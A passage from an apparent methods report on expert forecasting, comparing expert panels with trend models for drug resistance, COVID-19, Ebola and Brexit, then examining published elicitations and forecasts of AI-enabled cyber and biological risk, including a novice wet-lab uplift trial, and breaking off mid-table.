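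The experts again did poorly on the seed questions. Two British experts, one French and one Italian had calibration scores above 0.05. No Spanish expert did, nor did either method of pooling the Spanish answers. In each of the French and Italian panels, one expert received all the weight.

Extrapolation had also done badly in this field. Colson and her co-authors checked another team's projections of drug resistance in 2013, which were based on data from 2001 to 2007. Resistance was lower than projected in 17 of 18 European countries, and in 11 it was below the 95% interval. One likely reason is that doctors prescribe a drug less when resistance to it rises, which slows the increase.

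Forecasts for Italy depended heavily on the choice of model. *Klebsiella pneumoniae* is a common cause of hospital infections, and the share of it that resisted carbapenems, a group of last-line antibiotics, jumped from 1.3% in 2009 to 26.7% in 2011. For 2026, a model with no trend gave a 90% interval from 1% to 99%, and a model that extended the trend gave 98.7% to 99.9%. The experts thought the rate could level off or fall, because Italian hospitals had reacted to the jump. Europe's surveillance network has since recorded about 27% for both 2018 and 2021. The experts' reasoning has held up so far, and the trend model's forecast looks badly wrong.

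That is one case, and a favourable one. The two methods still disagree on another question, whether more than 1% of British *E. coli* would be resistant to carbapenems in 2026. The statistical models put the probability near zero, while the experts thought it at least as likely as not.

Trend lines were more accurate than experts on the cost of solar power but less accurate on resistance. The difference may be that people try to slow resistance, while nobody tries to stop solar panels from getting cheaper. Defenders also respond when AI cyber attacks increase, so a trend in attacks is probably a worse guide than a trend in benchmark scores.

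### COVID-19 and the arithmetic of doubling

McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed specialists in infectious disease modelling every week from February to May 2020 for *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. About 19 people answered each survey. At the start of each week, they forecast how many cases the United States would have reported by Sunday, and the researchers averaged their probabilities with equal weights.

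In the first four surveys, the pooled median was on average 51% below the actual count. In the next nine, the average error was only 2.5%, but errors in opposite directions cancel in an average like this. The fifth survey, on 16 and 17 March, was still much too low. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, report that the survey's pooled 80% interval for 22 March ran from about 7,100 to 24,200 cases, but the count was 33,404. For 29 March, the interval ended at 81,500 and the count was 139,061. Of the 18 experts, 15 had given no figure that high.

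Reported cases therefore grew 4.2-fold in a week, doubling every 3.4 days, partly because more people were getting tests. With growth this fast, a large error in the number is a small error in the date:

delay in days = doubling time × log₂(actual number/forecast number)

When cases double every 3.4 days, a forecast that is 51% too low is about one doubling, or 3.4 days, behind. But an expert who underestimates the growth rate falls further behind every week. If the expert assumes that cases double every five days, the forecast will be 37% too low after one week, 60% after two and 84% after four. The same calculation applies to forecasts of a human-caused epidemic or of an AI ability that doubles every few months.

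The experts did expect a large epidemic. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, their combined forecast put the chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year at 66%. A computer model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The reported death toll at the end of the year was about 337,000. The median of the experts' combined forecast was too low in all five surveys that asked about deaths. Its interval always included the outcome, but the intervals were very wide, with the lowest starting at 6,000 deaths and the highest ending at 1.7 million.

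### Experts and the public in Britain

In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, to forecast four quantities for the end of the year. They put the same questions to 2,086 members of the public. Everyone gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The last three columns of the table give the share of people whose range contained it.

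| Quantity | Experts' median | Outcome | Experts | Public, top quarter in numeracy | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 6.4 million | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 10 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 11.8 | 57% | 27% | 20% |

The experts did far better than the public but were still badly overconfident. Of the four outcomes, only the number of deaths is a count, and the other three are later estimates. The four questions are also related and concern a single epidemic, so they provide few independent tests, however many people answer them.

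The experts underestimated deaths and infections, but their figure for the worldwide death rate was more than twice the later estimate. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, forecasters mostly predicted too many deaths. Only 37% of the published forecasts were within 50% of the actual number. As with technology forecasts, an analyst could not correct these errors by always scaling the answers up.

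### What pooling repaired

Pooling helped the American panel considerably. All 13 of the pooled 90% intervals for weekly cases contained the count, including the one from 16 March, when the 80% interval missed it. A well-calibrated forecaster would achieve this about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the intervals were too wide, as McAndrew and Reich suspect. The pooled forecast was in the more accurate half on 36 of the 44 questions they could rank, and its average rank was better than that of any expert who had answered at least ten surveys.

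Individual experts did much worse at first. In each of the first five weeks, the typical expert's forecast of cases scored below a naive forecast that spread its probability evenly between the panel's lowest and highest answers. Averaging the experts' distributions made the forecast wide enough to contain the actual case counts, but the early medians were still too low because averaging could not remove an error the experts shared.

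The panel's estimates of total infections, including undetected ones, are the clearest example of a shared error. For early March, estimates from the experts and from computer models of the time were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those from most models fitted a year later. The experts probably relied on those early models, and everyone was working from the same sparse testing. Experts who estimate how often criminals already use AI likewise all depend on detected cases.

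McAndrew and Reich also tried weighting the experts by their past accuracy, but this did not significantly improve the predictions because the same people were not consistently more accurate from one survey to the next. Performance weights rely on stable differences in accuracy between experts, which may not exist when the situation changes every week.

### Experts against models in an Ebola outbreak

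*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025), a small study from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, compares experts with models more directly. It draws on interviews with 15 Ebola specialists, most of them from the World Health Organization or a London research school. Each month from November 2019 to March 2020, the experts forecast how many cases individual districts would report. Their pooled forecasts were about as accurate as those of two mathematical models, and no single expert beat the pool overall. The models had a small advantage because they used data up to the day before each month began, while some experts had answered two weeks earlier.

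The experts overestimated how many districts would have at least two cases and underestimated how many would have at least 20. They gave the town of Beni zero probability of passing 20 cases in January, and it had 22. Averaging probabilities can improve a panel's forecast when one member recognizes the risk, but not when everyone answers zero.

Munday and colleagues also describe two comparisons from the COVID-19 pandemic, one in Germany and Poland and one in Britain. In both, people forecast cases better than the models did but forecast deaths worse than the models' combined forecast. A plausible reason is that deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so models can predict them largely from existing data. Cases depend more on what governments and the public do next.

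### Forecasts with a condition attached

When the outcome depends on a decision that nobody has made yet, organisers often ask for one forecast per scenario. Barons and Aspinall (2019) did this for British food prices in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*. In July 2018 a panel of ten used Cooke's method to forecast how much prices would change by June 2020 if Britain left the European Union on 29 March 2019. The median forecast was a rise of 6.1% with a trade deal (90% interval −3% to +17%) and 22.5% without one (+1% to +52%).

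Britain instead left on 31 January 2020, and its trading arrangements stayed almost the same until the end of that year, so neither scenario had come about by June. Food prices rose by a few percent in the meantime. That is inside the panel's interval for a deal, but it is not evidence for or against the panel's accuracy.

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. Suppose one expert forecasts a 2% rise if there is no deal, and another forecasts 50%. If a deal is reached, nobody learns which expert was the better forecaster. If a panel makes 20 such forecasts and each condition has a 25% chance of coming true, the analyst can expect to score five. The unscored forecasts will tend to be about the drastic scenarios that worried people most, because those are usually the least likely.

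People can also disagree about whether a forecast's condition was met. In April 2020 McAndrew and Reich's panel forecast that Georgia would average 1,044 new cases a day in mid-May if the state continued to loosen its restrictions and 487 if it did not. The actual figure was about 595. The researchers judged the second scenario closer to what happened because the governor had extended the stay-at-home order for people at high risk, so they recorded an error of 18%. But Georgia had also let restaurants and hair salons reopen and had ended the order for most other residents. If that counts as loosening, the error was 75%.

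Two conditional forecasts can also differ for reasons other than the policy's effect. Governments tend to lift restrictions when cases are already falling, so an expert could forecast fewer cases if a state reopens without believing that reopening prevents infections. Similarly, developers may add safeguards mainly when a model looks dangerous, so an expert could expect more harm in the scenario with safeguards. To estimate the effect of the safeguards, an organiser has to ask the experts to assume the same model in both scenarios.

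Forecasts can depend on conditions that the question doesn't state. The experts on antibiotic resistance assumed that hospitals and governments would keep up their control programmes, but they mentioned this only in their spoken explanations. If those programmes had collapsed, an analyst who had only the numbers would have blamed the experts' judgment rather than the failed assumption.

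## Elicitations on AI misuse so far

Researchers have begun to run expert panels on AI misuse, but mostly to ask what would happen if AI had some ability, and rarely when AI will have it. A panel may conclude that attacks would succeed twice as often if a model could do a certain task, but someone still has to forecast when a model will be able to do it.

Delphi studies of AI are fairly common on subjects other than misuse. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 13 of them, on topics including health care and manufacturing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed biosecurity experts, mainly on how much certain AI abilities would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. It also asked them for some dates, which is unusual.

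### Two panels on cyber attacks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has used IDEA twice on cyber attacks. In the first exercise, a pilot, Murray and colleagues brought security experts together online for two hours. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The experts considered five challenges, which had taken people between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each, they estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in producing malicious software for an attack on a large company if it had access to an AI model that could solve that challenge but nothing harder.

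For each challenge, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. Hemming and colleagues allow weeks for the same steps. The experts also gave only one probability each time, without the lowest and highest plausible values that IDEA normally includes.

The organisers told the experts to assume a 25% chance of success without AI. Murray and colleagues report that the experts raised this to 30–35% with the models of the time and to 40–65% with a model that had mastered the benchmark. Four of the 40 challenges had taken people longer than the hardest one the experts saw, so "mastered" slightly overstates that model's ability.

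The experts had worked in two separate groups, and the table gives their final answers.

| Human time for the hardest challenge the model can solve | Group A | Group B | Mean of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% | 36% |
| 2 hours | 32–45% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 55–60% | 33% | 48% |
| 5.5 hours | 70–75% | 38% | 58% |

For the hardest challenge, none of the five final answers is between 40% and 65%, but the average is, because it combines two groups that disagreed. Group A thought many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model this capable would help them a lot. Group B thought the challenges were neat, isolated puzzles and real attacks are messier. If the organisers had run only group B, they would have reported 38% and complete agreement.

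Discussion helped in some cases. On the easiest challenge, one expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30%. But on the four-hour challenge, discussion widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. With two or three people in each group, this could easily be chance.

The split would greatly affect forecasts of when AI will reach a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a 50% chance of success. Group A's answers imply that AI reaches the threshold when a model can reliably solve the four-hour challenge. Group B's answers imply that even a model that solves the hardest of the five challenges doesn't reach it. The two groups would therefore disagree about the date even if they knew exactly when models would solve each challenge.

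The benchmark was the easier part to forecast. Leading models solved about 20% of Cybench in early 2025 and 55–60% that autumn. Extending that trend would put them at the top of the test by about the middle of 2026. Experts weren't needed for that estimate, and their time was better spent judging what a high score would mean for real attacks, which they disagreed about.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, followed IDEA much more closely. Nine experts, working in their own time, answered all four parts of the standard question and gave their reasons. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, then led an online discussion, and the experts answered again.

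The experts covered only one of nine attack scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals use software to lock the company's files until it pays. Even so, a full set came to 50 estimates per expert in each round, because the scenario has ten risk factors and each needed an estimate at five levels of AI ability. To reduce the work, the organisers left out steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

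The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI became more capable. This is partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a 50% chance of success can at most double, while the number of attackers could grow tenfold.

### Simulated experts

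For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible numbers.

They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the nine human experts. The two groups' probabilities differed by 6% on average and by at most 15%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound because the analyst multiplies the factors together. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9% of the original, so the estimated risk is about 11 times smaller. In the published totals, the human experts' estimates of the added risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

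The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since all five were the same model with the same training. They sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which is inconsistent, because the more capable AI can also do everything the weaker one can. The human experts mostly avoided this mistake, but they saw all the challenges at once, which may have prompted them to give steadily rising estimates.

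None of this shows whether the people or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They also describe their results as illustrations, not forecasts, so the study contains no dates.

### The chance of harm by a given year

Two larger panels have estimated the chance of harm within a fixed period. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at the University of Queensland, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere ran a three-round Delphi with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw charts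 of everyone's answers and read the written reasons for them, which is better feedback than a median alone.

On average, the experts gave a 21% chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyber attacks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if things carried on as usual. The average estimate was 12% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

The 21% covers several kinds of catastrophe, including an attack that kills a million people, a financial loss above $100 billion, and severe damage to democracy or privacy. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cyber crime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so an expert who added up losses over five years could reach $100 billion without any single disaster. They acknowledge that their examples of catastrophe may not be equally bad and that experts may have pictured different ones.

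The 21% average has a 95% interval of 15% to 28%. The interval describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but does not account for any bias they all share. The paper describes the figures as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, is worded less carefully, stating that 18 of the 24 risks "have more than a 10% chance" of causing catastrophic outcomes.

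The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, comes closer to giving a date. Its members answer monthly surveys individually, without discussion or a second round, so LEAP is a survey rather than a Delphi or IDEA panel. By November 2025, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public had answered at least one of the first three surveys. According to Murphy and colleagues, the institute ties part of its rewards to accuracy, and the typical expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

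The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026. One question was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Assuming such an event happens, both groups gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035.

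Splitting the question in two is a neat way to deal with "never". Experts first say how likely the event is at all, and then give dates that don't have to allow for its failing to happen. The drawback is that readers can easily take 2035 as the date by which the panel thinks a major event is as likely as not. To get the overall chance, they have to multiply:

chance by 2031 = 0.62 × 0.25 = 16%

chance by 2035 = 0.62 × 0.50 = 31%

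These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly the same result as multiplying each expert's two estimates and then taking the median. They imply that the chance passes 50% some time between 2035 and 2050.

The two panels are hard to reconcile. LEAP's experts gave about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that needs only 50 deaths and can have any AI-related cause. The Delphi experts gave 21% by late 2030 for weapons and cyber attacks alone, with a threshold of a million deaths. LEAP's event should be more likely, since its threshold is lower and its causes are broader. Some of the gap may come from the Delphi's wider range of non-fatal harms, and some from its use of means, which a few high answers can pull well above the median. The Delphi paper describes its results as consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but this is a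 weak test because a platform forecast of about 2% would pass it.

LEAP's dates are also not forecasts of misuse. Forecasters most often cited cyber attacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as causes. They cited deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often, in the same tier as transport accidents. The previous survey asked the institute's panel when it expected general AI, but an attacker may need only a much less capable system.

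Other questions in the June results are again conditional, this time on the pace of AI progress up to 2030. The median expert gave a 1% chance that a catastrophe linked to AI will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. The panel also forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion in the slow scenario and $31 billion in the rapid one. The actual figure should be out in 2027, but nobody can properly score either forecast until 2030, because nobody will know before then which scenario applied. A forecast for 2026 with no scenario attached would have made a good seed question.

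### Dates without probabilities

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has published dates for capabilities themselves, but they come from interviews rather than a structured elicitation. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* drew on conversations with 21 experts in late 2025. She predicts that commercial AI tools for biology will probably become easier for people with limited technical knowledge to use within 6 to 18 months, and that language models will probably be able to run biological research workflows at least as well as human experts within two to five years.

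The second prediction is close to what a developer with a biological threshold wants to know, but nobody can score it. "Likely" could mean 55% or 95%, and the scan doesn't give the number of experts who agreed or define which workflows count. The interviewees also disagreed about whether biology already has enough data for a smarter model to make large advances. Experts who think it does should expect an earlier date than those who think the data are too messy, but the scan reports only one range.

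The winter scan predicted significant improvements in how AI agents work with biological AI tools. A follow-up in spring 2026 described "steady, incremental progress" in those tools. Readers can't tell whether the two match, because neither scan set a measure of progress in advance.

An IDEA organiser could still use the interviews, because they are a quick way to find out where experts disagree and Teran lists the open questions clearly. The organiser could take one of these questions, name a set of laboratory tasks, and ask each expert for the probability that an AI system will complete the tasks as well as a trained scientist by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030.

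### Numbers the experts saw first

Experts in several of these studies had seen a number before they answered. In the pilot, every answer was at least 25%, the figure the organisers had supplied for the chance without AI. Some answers were 25.1% or 25.5%, which make sense only as small additions to that figure. This is partly appropriate, because the organisers had asked the experts to take 25% as given. But the organisers had taken the figure from professional forecasters in another study, and any error in it carries over into the results. If the true chance without AI is 10%, an analyst could add the pilot's 33-point increase for the hardest challenge and get 43%, or multiply by the pilot's factor of 2.3 and get 23%. The pilot provides no basis for choosing between these estimates.

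The order of the questions may have added to the effect. Some participants said they felt inclined to raise their answer each time because the challenges got steadily harder. Giving each expert the challenges in a different order would have spread this bias across the challenges, but it would also have made group discussion harder.

In the later cyber study, one expert probably overlooked the starting figure for a world without AI. The expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of that figure, which would mean that AI hinders attackers.

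LEAP's members also see past data with their questions. For the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI, the form gave 2% as the past figure, and the median expert forecast 18% by 2030. A later version of the source for the 2% gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Murphy and colleagues therefore describe the forecast as about four times the current level, but it was nine times the figure on the form. Only a second group given the corrected figure could have shown whether the experts would still have forecast 18%.

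The scale in the Delphi study may have anchored the experts' answers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported in 2005 that people lean towards giving equal probability to each category on a form. An expert with no idea would give each of five levels 20%, which is close to the panel's average for the worst risks. The experts did distinguish between risks, so the scale can't fully explain their answers, but they might have given lower figures if it had had nine levels below "catastrophic" instead of four. The later forms also arrived with each expert's previous answers filled in. Stable answers were therefore weak evidence of firm opinions, since experts repeated their earlier answers if they changed nothing.

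### Who agreed to take part

Most of the experts whom organisers approached did not take part.

| Exercise | Approached or listed | Took part | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEA pilot on cyber attacks | 20 | 9 | 7 answered every question |
| Later cyber study | 43 | 9 | 9 gave both rounds |
| Delphi on 24 risks | 826 through channels with records | 163 of these, 272 in all | 214 finished all three rounds |
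| LEAP | 4,013 on the organisers' lists | 280 of these, 339 in all | 277 answered the second survey |

About 40% of the Delphi panel joined through channels with no record of how many people had declined, including a public form where anyone could volunteer. The paper acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. The effect can be large. If an invitation list has equal numbers of worried and unworried experts, and 30% of the worried accept but only 10% of the others, three quarters of the panel will be worried.

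LEAP's organisers measured some of these differences. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded. These figures imply that people with ties to the movement were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as people without them, and that laboratory staff were about 40% as likely to respond as other invitees.

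The organisers gave more weight to the under-represented groups, and the results hardly changed. This is only partly reassuring, because the weighting assumes that the laboratory staff who answered think like those who didn't. The staff who know most about unreleased models may also be the least free to answer.

People also dropped out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) describes the second survey, which had 82% as many experts as the first three surveys combined. In the Delphi, 79% of the panel stayed to the end. The same losses do more damage in a small group. Two people left the IDEA pilot after an hour, and the organisers discarded the answers of two more who had misread the question, which left five estimates for each of the three harder challenges.

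Two misreadings among nine experts is a high rate, and the organisers confirmed them only by talking to people after the workshop. Survey organisers have less chance to do this. LEAP's organisers dropped a question about AI in schools because so many people had misunderstood it, but they missed the problem with the scenario question that they misreported in 2025.

### Nobody tested the experts

None of these exercises used seed questions to weight its experts. In the later cyber study, Murray and colleagues weighted the nine experts equally by averaging their probability distributions, which is a sensible default. To judge the experts without known answers, they also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. A correlation of 1 would mean that an expert's ranges always widened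 with distance from the group. The experts' correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38.

Scoring experts by how closely they agree with the group is a poor substitute for seed questions, because it penalizes confident disagreement even when the dissenter is right. If eight experts expect little change in the number of attackers and a ninth correctly expects a sudden jump, the ninth scores badly for being confident. Murray and colleagues accept that the whole group could be far from the truth.

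Nobody seems to have published a study using Cooke's weights to forecast when AI will reach a dangerous capability, although a company or government may have commissioned one privately. LEAP comes closest to testing its forecasters, as its organisers plan to check which members do well on questions that resolve soon and whether those members differ from the rest in their long-run views. Its superforecasters already have a record of accurate forecasts, but mostly on geopolitical questions.

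Ten seed questions would have made the ransomware form only about a fifth longer. The organisers could have asked for the next model's score on Cybench, or for the number of ransomware attacks on small companies that a government agency would report in the next quarter. Questions like the second would have been more useful, because the experts disagreed most about quantities. The simulated experts could have answered the same questions, and within months the organisers would have had some evidence on which of two risk estimates, more than ten times apart, to believe.

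## AI forecasts checked against outcomes

Panels on AI misuse have rarely asked questions whose answers can be checked soon, but several other sets of AI forecasts now have known outcomes. Most of these sets are about benchmark scores, but one is about how much AI helps novices in a laboratory, which is closer to what a developer with a threshold for biological risk needs to know.

### A virology test that AI passed early

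The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virologists developed and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, but a high score does not mean that a model can carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Even specialists scored only 21.1% on the questions without images.

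For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median respondent expected AI to pass this threshold after 2030. The researchers then measured how well virologists did and found that o3, an OpenAI model, had matched the best team by April 2025. The median forecast, made only months earlier, was more than five years too late.

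The researchers measured the human scores only after collecting the forecasts, so respondents had to guess how good the virologists were as well as how fast AI would improve. Some of the error may come from overrating the virologists, but probably not much. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that the best model's score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025, doubling at least every 15 months or so. On that trend, an expert who expected the best team to score twice as high as it did would be a little over a year late. The delay would be longer if progress slowed near the top of the test, but most of the five-year error must still come from underestimating AI.

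AI was also already close to the level of the best team when the experts answered. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, matched the median virologist. AI went from the level of a typical virologist to that of the best team in about a year.

The survey covered 13 hypothetical results of this kind, and most experts expected them between 2030 and 2040. By July 2025 AI had reached this one and probably another, on long written questions about biological threats. These two results don't show that all the panel's dates are too late, because checks made this early will mostly find errors in that direction. Nobody can tell that a date was too early until it has passed.

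### What the risk estimates meant

The study's main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI would match the best team of virologists in the first quarter of 2026.

Together, these figures limit how likely the experts can have thought that was. If p is the chance that AI matches the team by early 2026, then:

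0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × risk if AI does not match the team

The last term can't be negative, so p is at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. This limit is rough because the two medians may come from different people, but it fits the late dates.

Once o3 had matched the team, an expert who had given both figures and had since learned nothing else should have raised the estimate for 2028 to about 1.5%. Forecasters do not seem to have done so. When the institute later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about 2028, the median was again 0.3%, even though this question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The panels were different, and some members of the later one may not have known about o3, but the milestone seems to have worried people less once AI had passed it.

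One reason may be that experts who imagined AI matching top virologists by early 2026 also imagined fast progress in everything else, including hands-on help for novices. Another of their answers also suggests this. When they assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, their median risk estimate was 1.25%, slightly lower than for a high score on a written test, even though the practical ability should be far more alarming. The small difference could be chance, but the experts seem to have taken the test score as a sign of much more than it measures.

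Forecasts were much lower with safeguards. In the influenza scenario, the median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### A laboratory trial with the opposite result

In the laboratory trial of summer 2025, the experts erred in the opposite direction. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff supplied the equipment and materials but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The main outcome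 measured was the share of each group that completed the three core tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. The table shows the medians that Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column is the second figure divided by the first. Biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups.

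| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Five of 76 people succeeded without AI, and four of 77 succeeded with it. If the true success rate without AI had been 12%, five or fewer successes would have happened about 9% of the time, so chance could explain the error for that group. Chance can't explain the error for the group with AI, because at a true rate of 27%, four or fewer successes would have happened about once in a million trials.

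The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. However, the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, and the order in the table held in only a little over three quarters of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew.

The ranking of the forecasters also changes if they are judged on uplift, the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. The virologists' medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. The trial estimated the ratio at 0.8, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every ratio in the table. The trial showed that nearly everyone had overestimated how often novices with AI would succeed, but its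 estimate of uplift was too imprecise to show who had forecast it best.

So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, so they were even more optimistic than the forecasters they consulted. They note that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science, so part of this error may have nothing to do with AI.

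Other results were somewhat better for AI. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis added after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold uplift on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A small uplift is therefore more likely than none. On these figures, a tenfold uplift from the models of mid-2025 is very unlikely, at least for people like the participants.

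The participants may not have got the most out of the models. They had four hours of training, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group came to think AI helped them less, while the internet group became more convinced it would have helped. People without AI thus overrated it, much as the forecasters had.

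The trial is also a poor guide to a real attack. The organisers made success easier than it would be in real life by supplying materials that an attacker would have to obtain, splitting the work into separate tasks and simplifying some of them. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, and newer models make fewer mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models, so the forecasts of hands-on uplift have had only one proper test so far.

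### How forecasters changed their minds

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This reaction to a large surprise is modest, but it may be reasonable. A trial of novices is evidence about only part of the risk, because the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people. It is harder to explain why nine forecasters raised their estimates, unless they were reacting to other news or to the other forecasters.

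The range of opinion also narrowed a good deal. Parry and colleagues attribute this both to the trial's results and to forecasters seeing one another's predictions. The survey can't separate the two, so some of the agreement may be herding. A third group that saw only the results would have shown how much of the agreement came from evidence.

The forecasts for a repeat of the trial look anchored to the 5.2% that forecasters had just seen. For a repeat in 2026 with newer models, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. With 77 people in the group, the result would fall in that range only if exactly five people succeeded. Chance alone would move the result by about three percentage points in either direction, and models had improved for a year. For a repeat in 2030, the forecasters expected 11%.

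These forecasts are still useful, because anyone who runs the trial again can score them. The forecasters also said that if a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. An organiser can later check whether it did, which nobody could do with the panel that had answered 1.5%.

### A tournament from 2022

The best source for a larger set of questions is a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in several fields debated one another and could revise their forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published by the institute, reports the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

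| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

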